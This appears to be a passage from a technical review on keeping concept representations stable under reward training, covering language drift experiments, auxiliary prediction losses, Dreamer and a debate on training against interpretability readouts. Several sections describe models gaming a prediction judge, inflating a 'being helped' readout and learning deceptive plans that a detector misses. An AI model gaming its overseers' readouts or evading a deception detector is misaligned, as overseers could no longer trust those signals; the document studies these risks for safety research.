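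Cohen and colleagues propose a pessimistic reference as a remedy. It keeps a set of plausible models of the trusted people and gives each action the lowest probability that any of the models assigns. As long as the true model is in the set, a KL limit toward this reference is at least as strict as one toward the people themselves. Where the models disagree, the probabilities sum to less than one, and the agent uses the remainder to ask for help. How to compute a good approximation for a language model is an open question. They also accept that any such limit could hold back a superhuman system, but they still see their scheme as a way to get moderately superhuman performance without catastrophe.

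## Experiments on word meaning in agents trained by reward

Researchers tested anchors on words before testing them on the internal activity of large models. In a language game, one network sends a message to another, and both earn a reward if the second acts correctly on it. Researchers first train the networks on human language, so that the words start with known meanings, then train the networks by reward and check whether the words keep those meanings. Because they know what each word should mean, they can directly measure how far its meaning has drifted, which is much harder to do for a direction in activation space.

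Researchers usually call this change language drift. *Towards More Human-like AI Communication* (2023), a review of the field, compares it with change in human languages, where speakers also adapt to one another's conventions.

Words in these experiments are an imperfect comparison for concept representations, because anyone can read a message but a representation is hidden inside the network. Still, a sender and a receiver that train together can change a word's meaning and keep succeeding, much as one layer can rotate its activations while the next reverses the rotation. Results about anchors transfer less well, because a loss on messages acts directly on the words whose drift researchers measure, while a loss on a language model's output doesn't fix its internal activations. An anchor that fails in a language game is a bad sign for hidden representations, but one that succeeds there could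 still fail inside a network.

### Translating through English

In *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019) trained two agents on a translation game. The first agent translates a French sentence into English, and the second translates that English into German. The team pretrained both agents on translated talks, then trained them together on French and German captions of photographs. The first agent's reward was the log-probability that the second gave to the correct German caption. The second agent learned, by supervised training, to produce that caption from the first agent's English. The reward didn't depend on the quality of the English, and the team used the human English captions only for evaluation.

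They compared two anchors, both added to the first agent's reward:

$$R = \log p_B(g \mid m) + \beta_{\text{LM}} \log p_{\text{LM}}(m) + \beta_{\text{G}} \log p_{\text{G}}(v \mid m)$$

Here $m$ is the English message, $g$ the correct German caption, $v$ the photograph, and $p_B$ the second agent's probability. The middle term rewards messages that are likely under a separate language model. Together with the entropy bonus that the team also used, it resembles a KL penalty, but the reference is a general model of English that doesn't receive the French sentence as input. The term therefore measures whether a message looks like English, but not whether it translates the French. The last term is a form of grounding, which ties words to something outside language. It uses a frozen image-search model to score how well the message picks out the right photograph.

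The scores below are BLEU scores, which run from 0 to 100 and measure how many words and short phrases a translation shares with a human translation. The language model in these runs was trained on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles.

| Training | French–English BLEU | French–German BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| None after pretraining | 27.18 | 16.30 |
| Second agent only | 27.18 | 22.37 |
| Both agents, reward alone | 12.38 | 24.51 |
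| Reward and image grounding | 14.20 | 26.23 |
| Reward and language model | 21.63 | 26.88 |
| Reward and both anchors | 23.65 | 27.87 |

Training with reward alone improved the German but cut the English score by more than half. Some of the damage to the English was repetition, but some words also acquired new meanings. In one run, the first agent used "punk" for "child" in 15 of the 35 test sentences where the human caption had "child". No training text connected the two words, so the agents must have formed the link while training together. In another case, the message described an old man as "a old teaching", and the second agent still produced the correct German word for "man".

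Lee and colleagues argue that the language-model term preserves the form of English better than its meaning, and their word counts support this. They measured how often the first agent produced a word when the human translation contained it. Adding the language model raised this rate from 22% to 55% for the "to" of infinitives and from 57% to 72% for determiners such as "the". The rate barely changed for nouns (38% to 39%) and verbs (17% to 18%), and it fell for adjectives (32% to 21%). When grounding was also added, the rate rose to 43% for nouns, 26% for verbs and 33% for adjectives. A language model also assigned slightly higher probability to the English of the agents without grounding, even though it was further from the human translations.

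BLEU is a crude measure of drift in word meaning. It penalizes "kid" in place of "child" as heavily as "punk", although only "punk" is drift. It also falls when messages grow long, so the team capped each message at the length of the French sentence. Because the agents first learned from talks, an anchor that trains them toward the style of captions raises the score without preserving word meaning. This may partly explain why a language model trained on MS COCO image captions gave higher scores (25.05 alone and 26.24 with grounding) than one trained on WikiText.

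The benefit of grounding is also uncertain at this sample size. With WikiText, grounding raised English BLEU by 2 points, but the standard deviations over three runs were 1.25 without grounding and 1.91 with it. The team's significance test favoured grounding, but it compared one run with grounding to one without, so it couldn't account for variation between runs.

The anchors also raised the German score, from 24.51 to 26.88 and then 27.87. A penalty can't raise the best achievable reward, but these agents were far below it. A single network trained directly from French to German scored 30.73. Lee and colleagues suggest that the anchors helped by narrowing the search, since the first agent has to choose among about 20,000 tokens at every step. The anchors also brought in text and images that reward training alone lacked. Freezing the first agent prevented all drift in the English but limited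 the German score to 22.37.

### Fluent messages that people misunderstand

Testing whether a person can act on a message is a stricter test of its meaning. *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language* (Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman, 2020) used a game in which a speaker sees two cartoon scenes and describes one, and a listener has to pick the right one. Most of the speakers were first trained to caption images. After each speaker had trained with a listener, people took the listener's place and made 400 judgments per speaker. The results below are for difficult pairs of similar scenes, where guessing succeeds half the time. The last column gives the log-probability of the messages under a separate language model, where higher numbers mean more fluent English.

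| Speaker | Success with its training partner | Success with people | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captioner without reward training | 77% | 78% | −8.6 |
| Reward alone | 82% | 62% | −442 |
| Reward and KL penalty | 79% | 69% | −11.8 |
| Reward and captioning loss, weight 0.1 | 94% | 71% | −18.1 |
| Reward and captioning loss, weight 1 | 90% | 69% | −10.7 |
| Frozen captioner with a trained selector | 83% | 86% | −10.0 |

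Without an anchor, the speaker produced messages such as "it is camping camping", with the last word repeated many times. The KL penalty restored most of the fluency, but people still understood the speaker less often than they had understood the original captioner. Increasing the weight of the captioning loss tenfold made the messages more fluent but no more useful to people, so fluency alone would greatly overstate how well these anchors worked.

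Lazaridou and colleagues distinguish three kinds of drift. In structural drift, the language stops being grammatical, and in semantic drift, the message stops being true of the picture. In pragmatic drift, the training partner interprets a message differently than a person would.

The most successful speaker in the table used gradient separation, meaning that the reward never updated the captioner. The captioner proposed 20 captions, and a small trained selector chose the one most likely to lead a listener to the right scene. People did better with this speaker than with the original captioner. But the selector can only choose from what the captioner offers, and Lazaridou and colleagues expect this approach to do poorly with a general language model whose samples may not fit the task.

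Pragmatic drift can occur even when every message is fluent and true. A further experiment ensured this by having the selector choose among human captions of the target scene. When only the selector learned from the reward, the training partner succeeded 88% of the time and people 92%. When the reward also updated both agents' image-processing networks, the partner's success rate rose to 96% and people's fell to 88%. In one game the speaker sent "Mike has a hat", which was true of both scenes. The partner still chose correctly, perhaps because the pair had come to use the sentence for a yellow hat, or for a darker picture.

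No anchor on the wording could have caught this, because the wording was fine and the change was in how the listener used it. A feature penalty likewise does not constrain how later layers use the features.

Freezing the listener is one possible response, but it didn't help in every case. The team trained a listener on informative human captions, froze it, and used it to supply the reward. People's success rose from 69% to 75% with the KL-penalized speaker, stayed about the same, at 87%, with the frozen captioner and its selector, and fell from 71% to 68% with the speaker that had a captioning loss at weight 0.1.

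### Drift that resumes or arrives late

Neither study shows whether an anchor would have kept working under much longer training. Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020), in *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning*, tracked the translation game over time. They used an approximation that passes the gradient of the German loss back through the English words into the first agent, instead of a policy gradient. This method is closer to differentiating through a readout, and it caused similar damage.

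One of their anchors was replay, which adds the first agent's original French–English translation loss at each step, with a weight $\alpha$. They also introduced seeded iterated learning, which works in cycles. A copy of the current agents, called the teacher, trains on the reward for 4,000 steps. The original first agent, called the student, then spends 200 steps imitating the teacher's English, and the second agent adapts to the student for 300 steps. The resulting pair starts the next cycle. In only 200 steps of imitation, the student should learn the regular parts of the teacher's language but not its newly invented quirks.

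In the table, image search is the share of messages from which a separate model finds the right photograph among 20.

| Method | German BLEU | English BLEU | Image search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reward training | 15.68 | 29.39 | 21.9% |
| Reward alone | 27.11 | 14.50 | 9.7% |
| Replay, $\alpha = 0.1$ | 27.43 | 19.16 | 13.6% |
| Replay, $\alpha = 1$ | 27.35 | 29.73 | 23.7% |
| Replay, $\alpha = 5$ | 24.64 | 30.84 | 23.5% |
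| Seeded iterated learning | 28.29 | 29.40 | 21.7% |

Replay at a weight of 1 preserves the English without lowering the German score compared with reward alone. At a weight of 5, the German score drops by nearly 3 points. Seeded iterated learning does best on the task and keeps the English at its starting level, although the reward phase of each cycle has no anchor.

That protection lasts only as long as the cycles continue. When Lu and colleagues stopped them after 20,000, 40,000 or 60,000 steps and continued with ordinary reward training, the English score immediately began to fall steeply while the German score kept improving. Reward training had been causing drift throughout, and the imitation phases had been reversing it.

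Adding a KL penalty in these experiments made both the English and the German worse than reward alone at every weight the researchers tried. They blame the entropy part of the penalty, which encourages varied output, and the penalty without that part gave better results than reward alone. The reference was a language model trained on image captions, and it never saw the French sentence. The result therefore doesn't apply directly to the standard KL penalty in large models, where the reference sees the same prompt as the trained model.

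The table gives each run's scores at its best German result, so it can't show what happens afterwards. Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020) reported the later stages in *Supervised Seeded Iterated Learning for Interactive Language Learning*. Replay kept the English intact for about 150,000 steps, and then the English score suddenly collapsed. The collapse recurred across random seeds. A larger weight postponed it and lowered the German score. The researchers conclude in the main text that a larger weight only delays the problem, though they allow in the appendix that it might sometimes remove it.

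To find the cause, Lu and colleagues compared the directions in which the reward and the replay loss pushed the first agent's parameters. The two gradients were roughly at right angles for most of the run, but began to oppose each other when the English collapsed. The researchers suspect a mismatch between the data sets, because the replayed text came from talks and the reward from captions, but they say the exact mechanism is unclear.

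The reward and the anchor oppose each other even at the point where drift stops, so opposed gradients don't establish that the anchor has failed. But the simple force calculation doesn't predict a long flat period followed by a sudden fall, so at least one of its assumptions probably failed here. Even 100,000 flat steps therefore don't settle the test of levelling off, because collapse can still follow.

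Their remedy combines the two methods. The teacher trains on both the reward and the replay loss, while the student only imitates the teacher and so is never trained on two competing losses. The English didn't collapse in these runs, and its final BLEU was the highest of any method. The combined agent also predicted human translations better than seeded iterated learning did, though less well than replay alone.

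Average scores can be good even when the use of rare words has drifted. In sample translations from the earlier paper, the replay agent repeatedly used "kind" where it lacked a word, as in "a man doing the kind on a black barbecue". The agent from seeded iterated learning used "data" and invented variants such as "datad". A rare word contributes little to an average loss, just as a rare concept contributes little curvature to an anchor computed on general text.

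Lowe, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *On the interaction between supervision and self-play in emergent communication*, alternated blocks of supervised training on human captions with blocks of self-play, in which the agents train with each other on the reward. In their image game, the listener has to pick the described picture out of ten. Its accuracy on human language usually dropped after each block of self-play, and the next supervised block raised it above its previous level. Final accuracy was higher than with supervised training alone, with either 1,000 or 10,000 captions. Agents that ended with self-play and never returned to captions did much worse than those that alternated.

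Part of the benefit of supervising agents before self-play is that self-play can fill gaps in what they were taught. In a small version with ten words and ten objects, the team taught the agents only some of the words. Self-play then gave the untaught words sensible meanings, because the remaining words had to cover the remaining objects. In the reverse order, the agents first invented a complete code and supervision corrected only the words it covered, so two words could end up with the same meaning. Even agents given an invented language with exactly the right structure needed three times as many examples to learn the target language as agents that started with supervision.

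Lowe and colleagues conclude that the reward and the human examples each rule out languages that the other would allow. This is a more favourable view of the conflict than the force calculation suggests, and it depends on their stated assumption that the human language can earn a high reward. That assumption fails if the readout favours the word "thanks" over real help.

### One word with several uses

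*Multitasking Inhibits Semantic Drift* (Jacob, Lewis and Andreas, 2021) describes a way to reduce drift without adding an anchor. In the paper's simplest game, an instructor sees a triangle or a square and sends either "push red" or "push blue". An executor then pushes a button. The pair earns a reward if the executor pushes red after a triangle or blue after a square.

Each agent has a single parameter. The instructor sends the message that fits the shape with probability $\theta_I$, and the executor obeys the message's English meaning with probability $\theta_E$. The pair succeeds with probability

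$$\theta_I \theta_E + (1 - \theta_I)(1 - \theta_E)$$

because two reversals cancel out. If the instructor always sends the wrong colour and the executor always disobeys, they succeed every time. Training by gradient ascent in small steps gives, apart from a constant that only sets the speed,

$$\frac{d\theta_I}{dt} = \theta_E - \tfrac{1}{2}, \qquad \frac{d\theta_E}{dt} = \theta_I - \tfrac{1}{2}$$

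Each agent moves toward English usage if the other agent is better than chance at it, and away from it otherwise. The executor ends up reversing the words whenever the two starting values add up to less than 1 (Proposition 1 of the paper).

Take an instructor that starts at 0.3 and an executor that starts at 0.6. The executor understands English better than chance, but the sum is 0.9. Solving the equations gives

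$$\theta_E(t) = 0.5 - 0.05\,e^{t} + 0.15\,e^{-t}$$

The executor falls below one half at $t = 0.55$ and reaches zero at about $t = 2.3$. By then "push red" means "push blue", and the pair's reward has risen without ever falling, with its success rate going from 46% to 100%.

We can anchor the executor in this game by adding a penalty of $\tfrac{1}{2}\lambda(\theta_E - 0.6)^2$ for moving away from its starting point. We calculate that, from the same starting values, the outcome changes at $\lambda = 1.5$. With $\lambda = 1$, $\theta_E$ still falls below one half, but later, at $t = 0.86$, and the executor ends up obeying 10% of the time. With $\lambda = 2$, $\theta_E$ never falls below one half. The instructor gradually learns English usage instead, and the executor ends up obeying 85% of the time.

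So the same anchor only delays the reversal at one weight and prevents it at another. A moderate weight is enough here because English and reversed English earn the same reward, and the anchor only has to break the tie. When the drifted meaning earns more, the anchor has to keep counteracting the reward.

In another approach, Jacob and colleagues gave the executor a second instructor, whose task has the opposite rule, with blue after a triangle and red after a square. The messages keep their English meanings, but each instructor needs them in different situations. If both instructors start at the same value, their effects on the executor cancel at first, so a poor start can't make it drift from the English meanings. Because the executor obeys more often than not, each instructor learns to send the colour its task needs, and both then reward obedience. Proposition 2 states that an executor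 starting above one half never drifts in this setting, wherever the instructors start.

The proof relies on a simple game in which the two tasks are exact opposites with equal weight. Each agent has only one parameter, which builds in the assumption that different messages should lead to different actions. The proof also depends on the two instructors starting at the same value. If the first starts at 0.3 and the second at 0.5, then under the same equations an executor that starts at 0.6 falls below one half at about $t = 1.2$, and drift returns.

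Jacob and colleagues then tested the idea in MiniRTS, a strategy game in which players gather resources and build armies. The instructor chose among the 500 most common instructions from a collection of human games, and the executor controlled the units. Both first learned to imitate the human players and then trained on a reward for winning. In the multitask version, one executor took instructions from three instructors, each playing under different rules about which units beat which.

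To measure drift, the team told the executors to build particular units and recorded what they built. For each named unit, they calculated the probability of building the wrong one, from 0 to 1, and then added these probabilities together. The total was 2.98 for the executor trained on one set of rules and about a third lower, at 1.98, for the one trained on three, which still left a lot of mismatch. The totals cover only these two executors, so they don't show how much mismatch existed before reward training.

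In one of the errors, the executor built spearmen when told to build swordsmen. Spearmen were slightly stronger overall, so an executor that made this error tended to win more games. The meaning of "swordman" shifted more than most. The drifted meaning earned a higher reward than the original, unlike in the game with the coloured buttons.

The team also paired the trained executors with an instructor trained only to imitate people. Under the original rules, the single-task executor won 48.4% of games with this instructor and the multitask executor won 60.7%. Tripling the training raised these figures to 59.2% and 67.2%. After the same longer training, the executors won 86.9% and 90.6% with their own instructors. Drift accounts for only part of that gap, because the imitating instructor was also a weaker strategist. Multitask training lowered win rates little overall, but under one alternative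 set of rules it reached only 83.5% after the longer training, compared with 91.4% for single-task training.

Several uses of a concept representation play the same role as several instructors. Suppose a model relies on its "being helped" representation to predict gratitude, summarize news reports and answer questions about a story. A change that raises a reward score but spoils the other uses is then penalized in each of them. PTX can supply many such uses at once if its text is varied. Varied reward tasks can also weaken the pressure to change the representation, as the two instructors did when their effects on the executor cancelled out.

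Both effects require the uses to share one representation. Jacob and colleagues ensured this by giving every instructor the same executor. A large network has enough capacity to learn a second representation used only for the reward, while still using the original for prediction. A readout might then track either one.

### Readable reasoning

Reasoning models write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer, and the reward usually depends only on the answer. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese AI company DeepSeek reported that a model trained this way mixed languages within its reasoning. For the final R1 model, the company added a language-consistency reward, equal to the proportion of words in the reasoning that belong to the target language. It reported that this reward slightly reduced performance but made the text easier for people to read.

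Unlike the anchors in the translation game, this one slightly reduced task performance. It also constrains meaning even less than Lee and colleagues' language-model term did, since it only checks which language a word belongs to. "Punk" used for "child" would get a full score. Lazaridou and colleagues' test with human listeners suggests a better check, which is whether a reader who did not train with the model reaches the same answer from its written reasoning.

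## Agents that learn to predict, with shared or separated gradients

The speaker that people understood best in Lazaridou and colleagues' game was one whose captioner the reward never updated. Designers face the same choice inside a single agent that learns both to predict its surroundings and to earn reward. Let $\phi$ be the parameters that compute the agent's internal representation of what it observes. If the representation is shared, each training step moves them according to

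$$\Delta\phi \;\propto\; \nabla_\phi J - \lambda \nabla_\phi L_{\text{pred}}$$

where $J$ is the expected reward, $L_{\text{pred}}$ the prediction loss and $\lambda$ its weight. Prediction then works as an anchor, pulling against the reward as in the force calculation. Gradient separation deletes the term $\nabla_\phi J$. The reward trains only the parts of the agent that choose actions, and prediction alone trains the representation.

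### One representation for both losses

Reinforcement learning researchers first added prediction to agents to speed up learning, not to protect a representation. *Reinforcement Learning with Unsupervised Auxiliary Tasks* (2016), by Max Jaderberg and colleagues, introduced UNREAL, an agent trained on several extra tasks alongside its main one. One of these, pixel control, was to learn which actions would change each part of the screen the most. Another was to predict the next reward from the three preceding frames. The extra tasks shared parameters with the main policy, so training had to balance them against the reward.

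The review *Dealing with Sparse Rewards in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) points out that UNREAL's extra tasks influence its behaviour only by shaping the features the policy uses. Too much weight on pixel control could bias those features toward whatever changes the most pixels, and the agent might then seek out random flicker. An auxiliary loss preserves the information needed for its own task, which may not include the concept a developer cares about.

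Jaderberg and colleagues also proposed feature control, which uses the activation of a hidden unit in the agent's own network as an extra reward. This is an early example of a reward read from inside a network that is still learning.

What a shared representation comes to encode is easier to see in a small agent. Fang and Stachenfeld (2023), in *Predictive auxiliary objectives in deep RL mimic learning in the brain*, trained agents to find a hidden reward in an 8-by-8 grid. An encoder turned a picture of the grid into a short list of numbers $z_t$, in most runs ten of them. One network used $z_t$ to estimate the value of each action $a_t$, and another network, $T$, predicted how $z_t$ would change. In its simplest form, the prediction loss is

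$$\lVert z_t + T(z_t, a_t) - z_{t+1} \rVert^2$$

An encoder could bring this loss to zero by giving every position the same representation. A second term prevents that by pushing apart the representations of randomly chosen positions. Gradients from all the losses update the encoder.

Without the auxiliary losses, the representation expanded around the rewarded positions, more of its units stayed silent throughout the task, and different positions had more similar representations. With only the term that pushes positions apart, the representation spaced them evenly but did not reflect which ones were neighbours. Adding prediction made it follow the layout of the grid. Prediction also let agents learn the task with fewer units in $z_t$, which the spacing term alone did not.

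Even with prediction, the reward still affected the representation. In a simulated corridor task, units in the early layers of the encoder learned to distinguish the corridors, with a small but statistically significant preference for the rewarded one. Units in the prediction network also clustered near the reward on a circular track, even though that network's own task was only to predict the next state.

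Fang and Stachenfeld also found that prediction's advantage disappeared as they made the outcomes of actions more random. In another test, they trained agents, froze their encoders and scrambled the connections between positions while leaving the reward in place. Agents with the prediction loss then relearned the task more slowly than agents with only the spacing term, because their encoders were fitted to the old layout.

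The experiments show that a prediction loss can keep a representation from being limited to the information needed to earn reward. Because all these networks started from random parameters, the experiments don't show whether a prediction loss can preserve an already learned concept when a network is trained on a new reward.

### Next-observation prediction in language-model agents

Language-model agents act by writing text, such as a command or a message to a customer, and receive text back, so a natural prediction task is to write the next observation before it arrives. *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026) argues against using next-token loss for this task because it favours exact wording over meaning. For example, it penalizes "a mug is on the side table" when the real observation was "on the side table you see a mug". The paper also warns that training with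 this loss can make a model collapse.

Its alternative, RWML, uses reinforcement learning to train prediction. The model reads the history and a proposed action, reasons in writing, and then predicts the next observation. A separate embedding model converts the prediction and the real observation into vectors. The reward is 1 if the vectors are close enough and 0 otherwise. The objective also includes a KL penalty toward a reference model.

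The experiments used Qwen2.5-7B on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks described in text, and Qwen3-8B on τ²-bench, where an agent handles customer-service problems with software tools. The table gives scores out of 100, averaged over three runs.

| Training | ALFWorld | τ²-bench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.0 | 31.9 |
| Next-token loss on observations | 2.8 | 27.9 |
| RWML | 32.6 | 38.8 |
| Task reward | 81.0 | 38.0 |
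| Next-token loss, then task reward | 80.4 | 40.3 |
| RWML, then task reward | 87.9 | 43.7 |

A control run used the same data and training budget but rewarded only correct formatting. It scored 15.1 on ALFWorld and 32.2 on τ²-bench, so most of RWML's gain came from learning to predict.

The comparison with next-token loss is less clear because RWML differs from it in three ways, any of which could explain the difference in results. RWML scores predictions by their meaning, learns from the model's own samples, and lets the model reason before it predicts. The next-token version also trained only on observations, not actions, which may be why the model nearly stopped solving tasks until reward training restored that ability.

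A fairer test of next-token loss mixes observations with expert actions in one supervised training set. In the RWML paper's reproduction, this method scored 83.1 on ALFWorld and 43.3 on τ²-bench, compared with 82.5 and 43.7 for imitating the expert alone. The method's original ALFWorld results, which the paper also quotes, showed larger gains, from 78.1 to 82.8 on familiar tasks and from 64.1 to 70.3 on unfamiliar ones. Plain next-token loss therefore seems to do little harm when the model also trains on actions, and it may help.

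A model can game a judge that scores its predictions by meaning. When a language model that gave partial credit replaced the embedding model as judge, the ALFWorld score fell to 3.6, and the judge sometimes rewarded text that only exploited its scoring. A prediction objective is a less reliable anchor if the model can satisfy it without predicting well.

The paper measures how training changed general benchmark scores and model weights. After ALFWorld training, the score on MMLU-Redux, a test of general knowledge, fell from 77.3 to 67.2 with next-token loss and to 74.9 with RWML. For Qwen3-8B, both drops were under one point. The share of weights that changed by more than 0.1% was also larger after next-token training than after RWML. After later reward training, about as many weights had changed in the RWML model as in a model trained on the task reward alone.

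None of this measures what the model's representations encode. RWML also ends before training on the task reward begins, so nothing keeps the model's predictions accurate during reward training. The results are evidence that learning to predict helps an agent, but they don't show whether it keeps a concept's representation stable.

### Dreamer's separated gradients

Dreamer is a series of agents that learn a world model, a network that predicts what will happen after each action, and then practise inside it. In Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues (2020), *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models*, the second version, DreamerV2, learned Atari video games by repeating four steps:

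1. The agent plays the game and stores the images, actions and rewards.
2. The world model trains on the stored sequences. An encoder combines each image with a memory $h_t$ of earlier ones to produce a state $z_t$. From $h_t$ and $z_t$, other networks reconstruct the image, predict the reward and predict whether the game continues.
3. The world model stays fixed while it imagines 15 steps into the future, without producing images. Its reward predictor scores each imagined state. A critic learns to estimate the total reward to come, and an actor learns to choose actions that increase it.
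4. The actor plays the game, and its experience joins the store.

The reward predictor in the third step is a readout, and the actor trains entirely on its score. The actor can raise that score only by choosing actions that lead to higher-scoring states, not by changing how the world model represents the game.

This protection doesn't require a policy gradient. DreamerV2 uses a policy gradient on Atari, but for tasks such as controlling a simulated body, it differentiates the predicted value back through the imagined states to the actions. The original Dreamer, which *Dream to Control* (2019) describes, also differentiated through imagined states. The derivative passes through the world model, but only the actor's parameters change. Differentiating through a readout is therefore much less dangerous for a representation when the parameters that compute the representation stay fixed.

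The separation isn't complete, because learning to predict rewards updates the representation in the second step. That loss trains states to contain information about the reward, whereas the actor's objective would train them to score highly. The task can therefore still shape the representation, but training doesn't favor encoding a reward that the game didn't give.

Hafner and colleagues tested how much each signal contributes by stopping its gradient before it reached the representation. They scored the agents on each of 55 games as a fraction of the human world record, capped at 1.

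| Version of DreamerV2 | Mean score | Games better / worse / tied |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 0.25 | |
| No reward gradients into the representation | 0.24 | 15 / 22 / 18 |
| No image gradients into the representation | 0.01 | 3 / 51 / 1 |

The representation could thus learn from images alone almost everything that most games required. But without reward gradients, the uncapped average score relative to a professional player fell from 11.33 to 6.18, although a few games with very high scores dominate that average. Some games improved without reward gradients, so Hafner and colleagues suggest that representations learned this way may generalize better to new situations.

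Image prediction can miss small details that matter to the task. DreamerV2 did poorly at Video Pinball, and the researchers suspect this is because the ball occupies a single pixel. An error in one pixel adds very little to a loss averaged over the whole image, even when the game depends on that pixel.

Another ablation shows that prediction can itself degrade a representation. A network inside the world model guesses the next state before seeing the image, and a KL loss brings the guess and the state together. DreamerV2 divides this loss into two parts:

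$$0.8\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\mathrm{sg}(q)\,\|\,p\big) + 0.2\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q\,\|\,\mathrm{sg}(p)\big)$$

Here $q$ is the distribution of states computed with the image, $p$ is the guess without it, and $\mathrm{sg}$ means stop-gradient, which treats a quantity as a constant when calculating derivatives. The left-hand term improves the guess, while the right-hand term makes the state easier to guess, possibly by discarding detail. The researchers weighted the two terms unevenly so that a badly trained predictor wouldn't pull the representation toward its guesses. Without the uneven weighting, the mean score fell from 0.25 to 0.16.

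DreamerV3 gave a similar result on a more varied set of 14 tasks. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) found that performance depended mostly on reconstructing the inputs and much less on gradients from predicting reward and value. The ablation had to stop the value gradients too, which implies that estimates of future reward also shape DreamerV3's representation by default. *Combining Reconstruction and Contrastive Methods for Multimodal Representations in RL* (2023) presents a related agent whose representation receives no gradients from the actor or critic, but it also describes an earlier agent that let the critic's gradients through.

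The ablations measured scores, so they show that gradients can be separated with little loss of capability, but not that a fixed readout for a concept would have kept its meaning while the world model continued to learn.

### Byrnes's argument about beliefs and desires

AI safety researchers have long warned against training a model on a readout of its own thoughts. Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in 2022 that "optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability", because the model can learn to hide the thought instead of no longer having it. Steven Byrnes agrees in his 2026 post *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* that this is almost certainly a bad idea for current language models, but he argues that a brain-like design avoids the most obvious version of the problem.

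His argument starts from the claim that beliefs and desires are different things, which the brain stores in different places and updates in different ways. A person can expect rain without wanting it. Beliefs improve through prediction. Desires, in what he calls an oversimplified model, are a learned linear function of beliefs, which takes a thought or plan and returns a score for how good it is. In the notation used for readouts,

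$$b = f_\phi(o), \qquad V = v^\top b, \qquad r = w^\top b$$

where $o$ is what the agent observes, $b$ its belief activations, $V$ the desirability of a thought and $r$ a reward that a readout computes from the beliefs.

Byrnes claims that the brain has readouts of this kind. People react when they merely believe that a faraway friend is suffering, so something in the brain must compute a reward from their beliefs. That reward updates the desires $v$, while prediction updates the belief parameters $\phi$. He concludes that reward creates no gradient that directly makes the readout less faithful. If a high "being helped" score produces a large reward, the agent comes to want plans in which people receive help, but the reward doesn't directly train it to believe that they are receiving help when they aren't.

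One commenter doubted that the brain computes rewards from anything as complicated as another person's mental state. If that doubt is right, it would weaken the biological precedent, but the argument about gradients depends only on the agent's design. Dreamer already has most of that design, with its world model as the beliefs and its actor and critic as the desires. The remaining step would be to compute the reward from a concept in the world model while blocking the readout's gradient from changing that model.

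Byrnes cautions that indirect pathways remain between desires and beliefs, and that human social instincts that seem reliably kind in theory often fail to produce kindness. He doesn't regard the design as a solution for superintelligent AI, and he allows that it may not work at all.

On 13 February 2026 he added a correction, thanking Rhys Gould. Suppose the agent gets less reward when a readout detects deception, and it can already think of two deceptive plans, only one of which the readout detects. Prediction won't create the undetected plan or push the agent toward it. But if the agent happens to try that plan, the reward makes the agent more likely to use it again. The agent might also reach it in stages, through plans that the readout only partly detects and that get slightly more reward than the detected one.

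A small calculation shows what the correction means for the speed of drift. Let $p$ be the probability of the undetected plan, and suppose that it earns 1 more than the only alternative, an honest plan. If training adjusts the log-odds of the plan by gradient ascent in small steps, then

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = p^2(1-p)^2$$

because the log-odds rise at the rate $p(1-p)$ and a rise in log-odds changes $p$ at that rate again. Starting at 10%, the plan reaches even odds at $t = 13$. Starting at 1%, it takes until $t = 108$, and starting at 0.1%, until $t = 1{,}013$. A plan with probability zero never gets there. Gradient separation therefore helps most when the evasive plan doesn't yet exist among the agent's options. If the plan is merely rare, separation leaves a long delay.

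In the comments on the post, one reader suggested that the brain's readouts might be robust because an accurate model of other people is useful. Byrnes replied that usefulness keeps the model accurate but doesn't keep it connected to the readout. He thinks, for example, that some autistic adults unconsciously steer their attention so that another person's anger doesn't trigger an overwhelming innate reaction, though they still fully understand that the person is angry. Of the three tests, their representation of the anger passes the one for use but fails the one for tracking.

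The other issue is how to get this separation in a language model, where the same parameters predict text and choose actions. A commenter writing as "cloud" suggested gradient routing, which masks gradients so that a given training signal updates only selected parameters. The reward from the readout would update the parameters responsible for desires but not those responsible for beliefs. The commenter added that such parameters might not exist, and that it's unclear how to create them without losing performance. Developers might have to impose the division during pretraining, or might find it afterwards with interpretability tools. Even then, the model might learn to evade the readout indirectly.

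The last worry has some support. *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, considers removing a concept's direction from each gradient so that the model can't learn the concept. The essay reports that this eventually fails if the data favour learning the concept, because the model finds another way to express it. Routing by parameter is a different method, but training would put the same pressure on it if changing the protected beliefs were the easiest way to improve the reward.

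The disagreement has continued in posts that link to Byrnes's, including one from March 2026 predicting that alignment will probably look like "training on interp" and one from July titled *The Most Forbidden Technique is not always forbidden*.

### The route through changed data

Reward can change the representation indirectly, without any gradient passing between them, because an agent's behaviour determines what it observes. In DreamerV2, the reward trains the actor, the actor's games fill the replay buffer, and the world model trains on that buffer.

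This can improve a readout. Suppose an agent observes 1,000 street scenes, and somebody helps in 100 of them. People say "thanks" in 90 of the scenes with help and in 10 of those without. A model that receives the word "thanks" before the outcome should predict a 90% chance of help. Suppose the agent then learns that the word raises its "being helped" score, and prompts people to say it in 350 more scenes without help. The word now occurs in 450 scenes, and only 90 of them contain help, so a model that continues to learn will lower its estimate to 20%. The trick stops working because learning to predict has corrected the readout.

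The correction depends on the agent seeing what happens next. If the agent learns to walk away as soon as someone says "thanks", its data no longer include whether anyone received help, and the model can keep predicting that help is 90% likely. The readout can therefore stay wrong without the agent needing to hide anything from it.

An agent's behaviour can also weaken how strongly prediction anchors a concept by making the relevant scenes rare in its data, which lowers the curvature of the prediction loss. In a separated design, the reward gradient doesn't reach the representation, so low curvature alone wouldn't change it. But training on other predictions updates the same parameters and can overwrite a distinction that the agent rarely needs.

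Fang and Stachenfeld's experiments show that changed data can alter what units encode. After training, they exposed the agent to new sequences that connected a unit's preferred positions to positions it had previously ignored. At the swapped position, encoder units responded less to what they had preferred and more to what they had ignored. This pattern appeared only with the prediction loss, which kept the representation consistent with the new experience. A readout fitted before the new sequences would have become less accurate.

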